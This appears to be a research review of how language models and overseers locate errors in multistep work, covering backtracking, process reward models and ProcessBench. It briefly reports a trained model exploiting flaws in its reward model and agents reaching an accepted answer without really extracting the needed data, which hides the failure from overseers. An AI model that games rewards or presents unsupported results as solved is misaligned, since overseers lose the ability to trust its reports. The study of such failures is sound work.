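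Jha makes the most direct case against localization. Jha used the tests to identify suspicious lines in 177 of the failing programs. A model then either rewrote only those lines or wrote a new program without seeing the old one. The new programs succeeded 10.1 percent of the time, compared with 4.4 percent for the local edits. The edits were much shorter, averaging 22 tokens compared with 371, but even 16 edits per failing program solved fewer problems than one new program.

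This result is stronger evidence against patching a suspected error than against the value of knowing where the error is. The locations were guesses from test results, and the model had to fit its edit between lines it couldn't change. In almost half of the edits, it reproduced the removed text exactly. An overseer who knows where the first error is can instead discard everything from that point on and let the system continue.

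### The cost of starting over

Suppose a piece of work has *n* steps, and the system gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A fresh attempt succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. If the overseer knows that the first error is at step *k*, the system can resume after step *k*−1 and succeeds with probability *p*^(*n*−*k*+1). Until it succeeds, it has to write *n*/*p*ⁿ steps on average if it always starts afresh, and (*n*−*k*+1)/*p*^(*n*−*k*+1) steps if it always resumes from the clean prefix. With *p* = 0.95 and an error just past the middle, this gives:

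| Steps | First error | Fresh attempt succeeds | Resumed attempt succeeds | Steps written, fresh | Steps written, resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 74% | 86% | 8 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 11 | 36% | 60% | 56 | 17 |
| 100 | 51 | 0.6% | 7.7% | 16,890 | 650 |

Knowing where the error is saves over 16,000 steps in the hundred-step case but fewer than five in the six-step case, where locating the error might take more effort than it saves.

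In long tasks, even a poor guess at the error's location can save work. Suppose the overseer guesses afresh before each attempt, is right with probability *L*, and wastes the whole attempt when she is wrong. If all the resumed attempts are about equally long, resuming takes less work on average than restarting when *L* is greater than *p*^(*k*−1)·(*n*−*k*+1)/*n*. This threshold is 30 percent in the twenty-step case and 4 percent in the hundred-step case. However, an overseer who keeps resuming from the same point after the error will never succeed.

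In July 2026, Chitale, Madhavan and colleagues measured such savings in *Test-Time Scaling via Error Localization*. Their method, TTEL, compares the probability the model assigns to its own failed attempt with and without feedback, and uses the difference to find the step where the error occurred. It then cuts the attempt there and generates a new continuation. With Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, TTEL solved 71.0 percent of the problems within 64 attempts while generating 360,400 tokens, against 735,000 for independent sampling. It also beat the competing methods on two sets of competition mathematics problems. A problem counts as solved if any attempt is right, so somebody still has to recognize the right one.

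The difference seems larger in long runs by agents. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to repair 536 failed runs by teams of AI agents on web tasks. Up to three complete reruns repaired 6.9 percent of them. Resuming once from a step that looked suspicious repaired 20.2 percent, compared with 3.7 percent from a random step. Agents resuming from a suspicious step also received an instruction based on what seemed wrong, so the location may explain only part of the improvement. Complete reruns were also risky. When the researchers reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 new runs failed. With *D* that high and *R* at most 6.9 percent, at least 88 percent of an overseer's flags would have to be correct for a full rerun to be worthwhile.

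*ReTAC* (2026), which concerns spatial questions about videos, likewise reports lower scores on every task when the system used general reflection and a full restart instead of recovering from the failed stage.

The formula overstates the benefit of resuming when little of the failed attempt is worth keeping. *Detection Is Not Enough* estimates that at most 16 percent of LLaMA-2's failures had a correct beginning worth preserving. That estimate counts only false equations as errors, though, and a solution that adopts a wrong plan at step 3 may still have two good steps. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the model misreads the question every time, neither a fresh attempt nor a resumed one will help until somebody points out the misreading.

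### Where a verdict is not enough

In training, a verdict on the final answer rewards or penalizes every step alike. If one step makes a 100-step run fail, the other 99 are penalized too. To address this, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Irrecoverable*, use binary search to find the first step from which a run can no longer recover. Each round halves the number of steps left to search, so 100 steps need about seven rounds. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) locates errors more directly. A model is told only whether its answer was right and then revises it, and the differences between the two versions' token probabilities are concentrated in a small part of the text.

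Like TTEL, these methods use computation to turn a verdict that an error exists into the error's location. An overseer with reliable verdicts may therefore not have to find the error herself. If her verdicts are unreliable, mistakes in them will carry over to the search, and she will still need better detection.

A verdict also gives people little to act on. In one failed run that Luan and colleagues studied, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but they couldn't extract the weather data from the web pages. A complete rerun produced the accepted answer, 30 percent, but the agents acknowledged relying on general historical patterns. An overseer who saw only the verdict would consider the problem solved, although the agents still couldn't extract the data.

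Sometimes knowing where an error is isn't enough to understand it. In a case from *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples*, a program had to find the largest profit from buying at one price in a series and selling at a later one. The proof checker gave the line of the faulty claim and reported that the claim was false before the loop began. A counterexample with prices of 5, 3 and 7 showed why. Before any days were processed, the recorded profit was 0, but the claim already covered the whole series, including buying at 5 and selling at 7. The claim should have covered only the days processed so far.

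## Experiments that tell the model where the error is

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models often change right answers into wrong ones when they reconsider their reasoning without outside help. According to Tyen and colleagues, they also found that two well-known self-correction methods, Reflexion and RCI, owed their gains to using the true answer to decide when to stop revising. The models therefore didn't have to detect their own errors. This left open whether models revise badly because they can't find their errors or because they can't fix them. Tyen and colleagues tried to answer this question by telling models where the error was.

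### The 2023 experiment

They first built a dataset called BIG-Bench Mistake. It contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model of the time, to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, deducing an order from clues, multistep arithmetic, and closing a string of brackets in the right order. For each of the first four kinds, they chose 255 solutions with wrong answers and 45 with right ones. At least three people without special expertise looked for the first mistake in each of these solutions, and their answers agreed almost perfectly. For the brackets, a program labelled most of the solutions.

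A right answer didn't guarantee a sound solution. In one example, PaLM 2 had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step left out "hypochlorite", but its final answer had the word in the right place.

Tyen and colleagues then used three prompts to have five models name the first wrong step or say that there was none. With the first prompt, the model read the whole solution and named a step. With the second, it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each step, and its first "no" counted as the answer. With the third, it also reasoned about each step before giving the verdict. GPT-4 scored 39.8, 52.87 and 43.4 percent respectively, and 52.87 percent was the best overall score of any model.

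The more thorough prompts led to more false alarms. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step of the bracket puzzle solutions instead of reading them whole, it located 44 percent of the mistakes, up from 7 percent, but accepted 14 percent of the sound solutions, down from 98 percent. These solutions averaged more than 24 steps, so a model that judged every step had many chances to reject a sound one.

To test correction, the researchers had PaLM 2 redo its own solutions by a method called backtracking:

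1. PaLM 2 writes a solution at temperature 0, a setting at which it always chooses the most probable next token.
2. The researchers look up the first mistake in their labels. If there is none, they leave the solution alone.
3. They keep the steps before the mistake and have PaLM 2 write the next step again in eight versions, at temperature 1, which makes its choices more random.
4. They pick a version that differs from the original step.
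5. PaLM 2 continues from there, again at temperature 0, until it reaches an answer.

For comparison, they also ran the procedure from randomly chosen locations.

| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers broken, true location | Right answers broken, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 24% | 12% | 11% | 16% |
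| Tracking objects | 5.4 | 44% | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| Deduction | 8.3 | 37% | 22% | 11% | 13% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18% | 11% | 0% | 9% |
| Brackets | 24.5 | 18% | 5% | 7% | 16% |

Tyen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in self-correction was identifying mistakes rather than correcting them.

### Testing the inference

The comparison with random locations is good evidence that location matters. In both conditions PaLM 2 redid most of the wrong solutions, so the difference came mainly from where it restarted. Restarting at the true first mistake fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as restarting at a random location, and the ratio was highest for the longest solutions. Weak overseers are often in the position Tyen (2024) describes in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, where people usually don't know the right answer to a real problem but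 may still be able to spot a bad step.

Even with the true location, 56 to 82 percent of the wrong answers stayed wrong. In the pipeline formula, perfect localization would fix a further (1−*L*)(*c*−*c′*) of the flagged wrong answers, and perfect repair from the right step would fix a further *L*(1−*c*). Perfect repair would therefore fix more once *L* exceeds (*c*−*c′*)/(1−*c′*). If the random-location rates are used for *c′*, this threshold ranges from 8 percent for arithmetic to 30 percent for tracking objects. GPT-4, judging step by step, located 39 to 67 percent of the mistakes, depending on the task, so if it had supplied the locations, perfect repair by PaLM 2 would have raised accuracy more than perfect localization.

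The repair method was crude, though. The researchers cut off PaLM 2's solution and let it continue, with only one attempt and without telling it that it had made an error. As *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* notes, continuing from a correct beginning requires only the abilities used to write the original solution. A model that was told what had gone wrong might repair more errors.

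"Mistake finding" also covers two abilities, detecting that a solution contains a mistake and locating it, because a model scores zero on a faulty solution whether it answers "no mistake" or names the wrong step. When GPT-3.5 Turbo read the arithmetic solutions whole, it located none of the mistakes but accepted 97 percent of the correct solutions. Its weighted F1 score for detection was 3.8, and a checker that accepted every solution would get 3.9, so the model failed to detect the mistakes, which it had to do before it could locate them.

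GPT-4's detection is harder to judge, because the score compares its verdicts with whether the final answer is right, and a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. Working step by step, GPT-4 scored between 76 and 86 on the five tasks, while a checker that rejects everything scores 78. In the deduction puzzles, at least 39 of the 45 solutions with right answers contained a mistake, so a checker that detected every mistake would have scored only about 82.5, slightly less than GPT-4's 83.4. In word sorting, where such solutions were rarer, a perfect detector would have scored about 96 and GPT-4 scored 85, which does show a weakness in detection.

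Tyen and colleagues also simulated classifiers that named the true error step a set share of the time and a wrong step otherwise. They judged backtracking effective once the classifier was about 60 to 70 percent accurate, where in most tasks the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers broken. But comparing these shares assumes that right and wrong answers are equally common. The researchers calculated that, for the object-tracking task, backtracking from the true location would raise an answer accuracy of 50 percent to 68.6 percent but lower one of 99 percent to 92.8 percent. Accuracy can fall because some solutions with right answers contain mistakes, and redoing them can spoil the answer. The estimates of this damage are rough, since most tasks had only 45 solutions with right answers.

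The researchers then trained a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Otter, on four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth. It located mistakes with 6 to 38 percent accuracy, well short of the threshold. GPT-4 did reach the threshold on two tasks with prompting alone. It scored 91 percent on tracking objects when it reasoned about each step, and 68 percent on deduction when it gave only verdicts.

All these models are now old, but newer ones still struggle to locate errors in long pieces of work. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the best model judged 81.6 percent of an agent's steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8 percent of cases. Six judges in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found the exact first mistake in 7 to 27 percent of long software-engineering runs. *PRISM-Bench* (2025), which uses visual puzzles,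 reports that models could detect errors but failed to identify their source. This gap between detection and location supports the claim about localization. The 2023 scores could not establish the gap because they combined the two abilities.

### Models that locate their own errors

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, an oracle judged whether the final answer was correct, but models had to locate the error themselves. The paper's method, Thought-ICS, makes a model write one thought at a time, each a single observation, calculation or deduction. If the final answer is wrong, the model is shown its numbered thoughts and has to identify where the error originated, rather than where it became visible. The program deletes that thought and everything after it, and the model continues from the remaining thoughts. The researchers tested eight models with 3 to 120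 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

One problem was to find the distance between two parallel lines. In its third thought, Qwen2.5-32B used a wrong method to project one vector onto another. After being told that its answer was wrong, it picked the fourth thought as the source of the error and restarted from there. This left the faulty method in place, so it got another wrong answer. It then picked the third thought, used a different method and found the correct distance, 7.

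When solutions were split into separate thoughts, the models' choices left a clean prefix in 36 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the same solutions were presented as continuous text, the range was 17 to 67 percent. Both ranges are measured against the reference locations that the three Claude models chose. Much of the gap arose because models had to quote the faulty passage word for word to locate an error in continuous text, and 27 percent of their attempts were unusable, compared with under 1 percent when they only had to give a number. Where both methods produced a usable location, separate thoughts were clearly better only for models with at least 14 billion parameters.

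Part of the 2.7-fold advantage of resuming from a clean prefix may come from differences in problem difficulty, since easy problems are probably easier both to diagnose and to solve. The 2023 experiment avoids this bias by using random locations, and its ratios ranged from 1.7 to 3.5, so 2.7 seems about right.

Over up to ten rounds with the oracle's verdict, accuracy rose by 15 to 31 percentage points. It is unclear how much of this came from localization. A model that gets ten tries and an oracle that stops it at a correct answer will improve even if it restarts at random, especially on multiple-choice questions. Llama 3B's accuracy rose from 17 to 51 percent on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but only from 8 to 22 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition where it had to produce the answer itself. The researchers compared the method with ten fresh solutions, but chose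 among those by majority vote. A fairer comparison would have let the oracle pick from the fresh solutions too.

Without the oracle, the models also had to detect their errors, the step the paper describes as the bottleneck. On the first check, recall was 55 percent and specificity was 89 percent. Recall over all rounds was 76 percent. The models differed widely on the first check, when Qwen2.5-7B flagged 15 percent of its wrong answers and GPT-OSS-120B flagged 88 percent.

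Detection does not look like the bottleneck for GPT-OSS-120B. Its accuracy rose by 22 points without an oracle when the researchers passed its explanation of the error to the later stages, and by about 19 points with the oracle's verdict but no explanation. The explanation apparently helped this model at least as much as a perfect verdict. Rewriting the whole solution after similar criticism did nearly as well as backtracking, and the 2.4-point difference may be due to chance. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote about 10,000 tokens of checking per problem, compared with an average of around 500 for its first solutions, so its checking may amount to solving the problem again.

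### Explaining the error as well as locating it

If explanations help, good ones from outside the model should help more. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had 16 programmers explain what was wrong with 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests. Two programmers explained each program's errors, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs from each explanation. It did the same with its own explanations.

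| Difficulty | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanations | Repairs that passed, human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Overall | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The tests had already detected the failures and GPT-4 made all the repairs, so only the diagnosis differed. Better diagnosis led to more successful repairs. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones.

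However, the programmers sometimes did more than locate an error. In 23 of the 80 human comments, they suggested a large change, such as treating the task as a different kind of problem, and an error of that sort isn't confined to one line. Even with human help, almost half of all repairs failed, as did 85 percent of those on competition problems. Olausson and colleagues sought feedback from expert programmers, so the gains may be smaller when the overseer could not have written the program herself.

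In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to give a model nearly perfect feedback. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. Its feedback identified the wrong step and explained how to proceed without revealing the answer, and the first model had up to ten more attempts. On AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 percent with this feedback and 46.7 percent when the feedback was only that its answer was wrong. Feedback on where and why an answer fails can therefore help much more than feedback that it is wrong, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of locating the error from the effect of the accompanying advice.

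Yet the models stopped improving well before they had solved all the problems that the feedback should have let them solve. On AIME, even the best of them finished 15 to 25 points below the score they would have reached by solving all of those problems. Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. It classified 63 to 100 percent of them, depending on the version and the dataset, as cases where the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude failed to use it. Human annotators agreed with 96 percent of a sample of these classifications.

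Some of these failures had nothing to do with difficulty. A model can eventually answer a multiple-choice question correctly by never repeating a rejected option, but the models often kept giving the same one or two options across rounds. Generating 25 answers at a time and discarding those that had already failed raised accuracy, though it still fell short of the ceiling. The researchers found no sign that overconfidence, familiarity with the subject or the length of the reasoning explained the problem.

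The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and Jiang and colleagues saw hints that newer ones used feedback better. Their result is still evidence against treating repair as the easy step. An overseer who returns work with an accurate comment has to check whether the system acted on it.

### Presenting the error as someone else's

A model's response to an error also depends on whose error it appears to be. In June 2026, *The Self-Correction Illusion* reported experiments in which researchers inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own thoughts and told the model to audit its reasoning. In other runs, they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the model's memory. They counted how often the model explicitly named and rejected the claim.

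In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these outside sources significantly increased the rejection rate, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination used only 30 problems, but the largest effects are far too big to be due to chance. In arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the false claim when the claim appeared only among the model's own thoughts, but rejected it 87 percent of the time when it also appeared as a memory. Drawing attention to the claim wasn't enough to produce the effect. Repeating it among Qwen2.5-72B's own thoughts raised the rate by only 7 points, compared with 53 points when it appeared as a memory.

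The accuracy of the final answers, however, barely changed. Llama got 70 percent of them right while rejecting none of the false claims, because it often recalculated correctly without comment. When the claim appeared as a memory, it got 57 percent right, though the drop may be due to chance. The experiment therefore measured whether a model reports an error, not whether it repairs one. This is still useful to an overseer who reads the model's account of its work, because a model that doesn't mention an error may have either worked around it or built on it.

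In a separate test, the source of a false claim did affect the answers. On arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had already solved, a false claim in its own reasoning ended up in its final answer 83 percent of the time, while the same claim from an outside source did so at most 3 percent of the time. An overseer who uses a model to check its own output may therefore get better results by presenting that output as another author's.

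Neither test measures localization, because the researchers chose the false claim and pointed the model to it. The effect may also be fading, since DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, rejected the false claim in every trial, whatever its apparent source.

### Checking each line as the model writes it

A checker can help even when it is far less capable than the model it checks. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) had an ordinary program read a model's mathematics as the model wrote it. Whenever the model completed an equation, the program computed both sides numerically, in about 25 milliseconds. If they differed, it interrupted the model, added a note saying that the line was wrong and giving the two values, and let the model continue. The program couldn't solve the problem or determine whether an equation was relevant, but a failed check both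 detected an error and located it.

Elimelech and colleagues ran three open models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, five times each. Accuracy rose from 62.4 to 68.0 percent for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2 to 48.2 percent for Gemma 4 12B, and from 23.4 to 24.8 percent for Qwen3-4B. The answers became only 6 to 7 percent longer.

The gains were limited first by how many errors the program could detect. Depending on the model, it found a false equation in 22 to 72 percent of the answers that were wrong without its help. It could not detect a misread question or a bad plan carried out correctly.

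Even when the program found a false equation in a wrong answer and interrupted the model, the answer became right in only 21 to 51 percent of cases. This range overstates the benefit of interrupting, because the models' answers vary between attempts and some would have been right on a second try anyway. Across all the answers with a detected error, accuracy was only 6 to 10 percentage points higher with the interruptions than without.

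Recovery depended largely on whether the model could already solve the problem. About 82 percent of Qwen3-30B's improvement came from problems that it had solved in one, two or three of four unaided attempts. It was able to solve these problems but sometimes made a mistake, so pointing out the mistake was often enough. On problems that it had failed all four times, telling it which line was false helped much less.

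## Process supervision: labelling the first wrong step

Knowing where errors occur can also help when training a model. In process supervision, people or programs mark where each of a large number of solutions goes wrong. Developers use these marks to train a process reward model, which scores each step of new solutions. Outcome supervision records only whether each solution reached the right answer. Both methods use solutions that anyone can read in full, but according to *The Critical Horizon* (2026), judgements of whether each step is valid are scarce and may require a human expert or a formal checker.

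### Step labels from people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two methods at DeepMind on grade-school mathematics. Annotators read a problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step was false or the model would have to undo that step to reach the right solution. All earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect.

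The researchers trained one reward model on step labels and another on outcomes, then used each to choose among 96 solutions to each problem. The final answer was wrong on 14.1 percent of problems with the step-trained model and 14.8 percent with the outcome-trained model. Among the chosen solutions with right answers, 3.5 percent contained a wrong step with the step-trained model and 4.4 percent with the outcome-trained model. Step labels therefore improved the results very little, but the annotators had labelled only 1,560 solutions, and the step-trained model started from the outcome-trained model's parameters.

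The outcome model had also learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold in other fields, because in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

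In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral meant that the step was correct but made no progress towards the solution. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75 percent of the time on 30 test questions.

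The labellers knew the right final answer but saw no reference solution, which might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem. Most of the solutions they read were wrong but convincing, because the researchers chose ones with wrong answers that their current reward model had scored highly. Each of these was likely to contain an error the model had missed. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

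In nearly all of the dataset, labelling ended at the first negative step. One reason was to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple, since process supervision then adds only the location of the first mistake. Another was to limit the labellers' work. When the final answer is hard to check, a labeller has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct, so recording its location takes little extra effort. Labels after the first error are also hard to define. In the pens example, step 3 correctly divides the wrong number, and labellers could reasonably call it either right or wrong.

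The process model picked a correct answer for 78.2 percent of 500 competition problems, choosing from 1,860 attempts at each. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts at each, it reached 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for an outcome model and 61.3 percent for a majority vote. The process and outcome models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also trained small models of both kinds on the same solutions, using the large process model instead of humans to label them. In that comparison, step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data.

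Lightman and colleagues think this is because step labels identify which part of a solution is wrong. Most attempts at hard problems fail somewhere, so a model learns little from a label that only marks the whole attempt as a failure. Their tests required the reward model to pick out a solution with the right answer, which is closer to detection than to localization. The results therefore show that training on error locations can produce a better detector, but they don't measure how well it locates errors.

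The reward model still missed subtle errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves one back. The reward model accepted a step that counted five ways for Bob to return the colour he had received. There are ten, because he has two balls of that colour to choose from.

### Labels from sampled completions

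Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to derive them from final answers. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) describes the method behind Math-Shepherd, a 2024 dataset. A program cuts a solution off after each step, and a language model completes it several times. The step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer.

Suppose a model completes the pens solution 20 times from the end of each step. Perhaps 18 of the completions from step 1 reach the correct answer of 36 euros, only one from step 2 does, because it corrects the bad subtraction, and none from step 3 do. The sharp drop at step 2 shows that the error is there. These shares can fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, unlike human labels, which are either 0 or 1, and *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains its reward model to predict the shares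 directly.

Binary search, which Liang and colleagues used for failed agent runs, takes less work when only the first error is needed. Suppose a 16-step solution goes wrong at step 11. The program samples eight completions from the first 8 steps, and some succeed, so the error comes later. It does the same from the first 12 steps, and none succeed, so the error is in steps 9 to 12. Testing the first 10 steps and then the first 11 narrows it to step 11. These four rounds take 32 completions, whereas testing after every step would take 128.

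The search misplaces the error if it judges a sound beginning faulty or a faulty one sound. If the model reaches the right answer in 20 percent of completions from a sound beginning, all eight completions will fail 17 percent of the time, and the search will place the error too early. If it reaches the right answer in 10 percent of completions from a faulty beginning, at least one of eight will succeed 57 percent of the time, and the search will place the error too late. Requiring two successes instead of one lowers the risk of accepting a faulty beginning to 19 percent but raises the risk of rejecting a sound one to 50 percent.

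More completions reduce this noise, but they can't fix the underlying problem, which Pisano and Navigli describe as measuring a step's usefulness rather than its correctness. A wrong step scores well if the model often corrects it later. If the model can't solve the problem, every step scores badly, even the correct ones, so the method is unsuitable for a weak model labelling work beyond its ability. A completion can also reach the right answer through wrong steps and still count as a success.

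These flaws seem to matter in practice. When Zheng and colleagues tested how well process reward models find first errors, a model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels averaged 31.5, and a model they trained themselves on PRM800K averaged 56.5. The two started from different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

A program that encodes the rules of a task can label steps exactly. Pisano and Navigli generated about a million steps in planning problems, such as rearranging blocks or pushing boxes through a warehouse. A planner graded each action on a five-level scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (part of an optimal plan), with 0.25 for an action that makes the goal unreachable. Adding these labels to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd improved the resulting reward models, especially outside mathematics. But few tasks that need a human overseer have such a program.

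### Recovery from errors, and training without labels

Stopping at the first error leaves PRM800K with few examples of recovery, although current models often correct themselves as they work. In September 2026, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, proposed a reward model that allows for it. For each step, the model estimates the probability *α* that the step breaks sound reasoning and the probability *β* that it repairs faulty reasoning. If the reasoning was sound before the step with probability *p*, it is sound afterwards with probability

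*p*(1−*α*) + (1−*p*)*β*

Suppose *p* is 0.98 after the first step of the pens solution. The bad subtraction, with *α* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.05, lowers it to about 0.10. If the next step corrects 71 to 81, with *α* = 0.02 and *β* = 0.9, *p* rises to about 0.91. Because each value of *p* depends on the previous one, a label on the final answer also influences the model's estimates for earlier steps. The researchers could therefore combine a fifth of PRM800K with a larger set of outcome labels, and they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on different parts of this mixture.

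| Training | Choosing the best of several answers | Finding the first error (ProcessBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0 | 58.3 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2 | 56.2 |
| Both, no repair allowed | 73.6 | 64.5 |
| Both | 74.4 | 65.8 |

Adding step labels to outcome labels improved error localization by almost 10 points, but improved answer selection by only 0.2 points. This suggests that a developer who only wants to select good answers can do nearly as well without locating errors, at least when many answers can be checked.

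A study from May 2026 separates the two abilities even more clearly. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a reward model with neither step labels nor final answers. They took a solution, marked the steps before a supposed first error with a plus and the supposed error with a minus, and measured how probable a language model found these marks. For an error at step *j*, the score is

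log *p*⁻(*j*) + Σ log *p*⁺(*t*), summed over all steps *t* before *j*

where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus. They scored several marked solutions together in one prompt, so that the earlier ones served as examples for the later ones, and trained a reward model to choose the error positions with the highest joint score.

On ProcessBench, this raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 37 to 48, still below the 56.5 of the smaller model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K. But a better ability to locate errors made almost no difference when Gadetsky and colleagues used reward models to choose among eight answers. The unsupervised model gave 60.1 percent accuracy, and five supervised models gave between 60.0 and 60.8 percent, although their ProcessBench averages ranged from 26.6 to 56.5. Perfect choices would have given 69.1 percent.

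The unsupervised model also worked well as a source of training rewards. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards from a comparable supervised model, it learned to exploit flaws in the rewards in fewer than 50 rounds. With the unsupervised model's rewards, it completed training without any sign of exploitation. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually exploited both sets of rewards. The researchers have not fully explained the difference, but it is further evidence that how well a reward model locates errors is a poor guide to its usefulness.

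### How experts and models do on ProcessBench

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the first error in each. Even these experts hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

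Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same answer. They discarded about 30 percent of the solutions, nearly all because no three experts agreed. Agreement on the remaining ones still varied:

| Problem set | First three experts agreed, faulty solutions | First three experts agreed, sound solutions | Right answers reached with a wrong step |
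|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 67% | 96% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59% | 92% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 53% | 85% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 48% | 80% | 51.8% |

Experts agreed much more often that a sound solution was sound than on where a faulty one went wrong. This is partly because a faulty solution offers more ways to disagree. The last column also limits how far the earlier finding that outcome labels can teach a model to judge steps generalizes. That finding came from grade-school problems, where a right answer nearly always means sound steps. On the hardest problems, slightly more than half of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step.

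In late 2024, the best process reward model averaged 56.5 on ProcessBench. General models prompted to find the first error ranged from 5.1 for Llama 3.1 8B to 87.9 for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, with GPT-4o at 61.9. Judging by the agreement figures, a single expert would have averaged about 91 against the final labels, but this overstates the experts' accuracy because each expert's vote helped decide the label.

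ProcessBench is close to its ceiling for frontier models, because a small reasoning model from 2024 already came within about three points of an individual expert. Uncertain labels could account for much of the remaining gap. The 2026 studies that still use the benchmark mostly test small reward models and open models, which still have room to improve on it. For example, Gan and colleagues' score of 65.8 is over 20 points below o1-mini's.

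A high score on ProcessBench doesn't mean that a model can locate errors in harder work. The solutions discarded from ProcessBench probably included many of the most difficult cases, and GPT-5 was far from reliable at finding the first error in the harder solutions of *Hard2Verify*.

### Correcting a solution in order to find its error

ProcessBench's experts needed reference solutions, but Srivatsa and colleagues found that models from 2024 made limited use of them. To address this, they had each model first correct the student's solution, using the reference solution but keeping the student's method as far as possible. The model then compared the original with the corrected version to find the first error.

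| First errors found | School problems: no solution | School: reference | School: corrected version | Advanced: no solution | Advanced: reference | Advanced: corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 43% | 50% | 61% | 20% | 24% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | 62% | 65% | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 65% | 39% | 44% | 49% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 55% | 64% | 64% | 43% | 50% | 51% |

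The corrected version helped Llama 3 70B most. LearnLM, which Google built for teaching, gained almost nothing, perhaps because it had already learned to compare students' work with a reference solution.

In one case, a student took six steps and introduced an unknown *x*, while the reference solution took three steps without using *x*. The two solutions' intermediate results didn't match until the student's fourth step, so a difference between them was weak evidence of an error. In a corrected copy of the student's solution, the steps line up, so the first difference is probably the mistake. A statistical analysis supported this explanation, since the best predictor of whether a model found the error was how closely the comparison solution matched the student's work.

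This reverses the usual order of detection, localization and repair. The model repairs the work first, then locates the error from what changed. An overseer could also locate errors by comparing the work with any trustworthy solution, even one that uses a different method, but if the solution comes from a stronger system, she first has to check it.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

A checker that judges steps in order usually reports the first one it rejects. In September 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argued that this may be only where the error becomes visible. In medical reasoning, for instance, an early decision can put a diagnosis on the wrong track while the next few statements all remain plausible. Their method, PRO, has a language model search backwards from the visible error:

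1. The model checks whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and whether it provides a sound basis for the next step.
2. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model splits it and the next step into smaller pieces and checks them again.
3. The earliest failure that remains is where the error shows. The model lists up to five steps that might have caused it, including this one.
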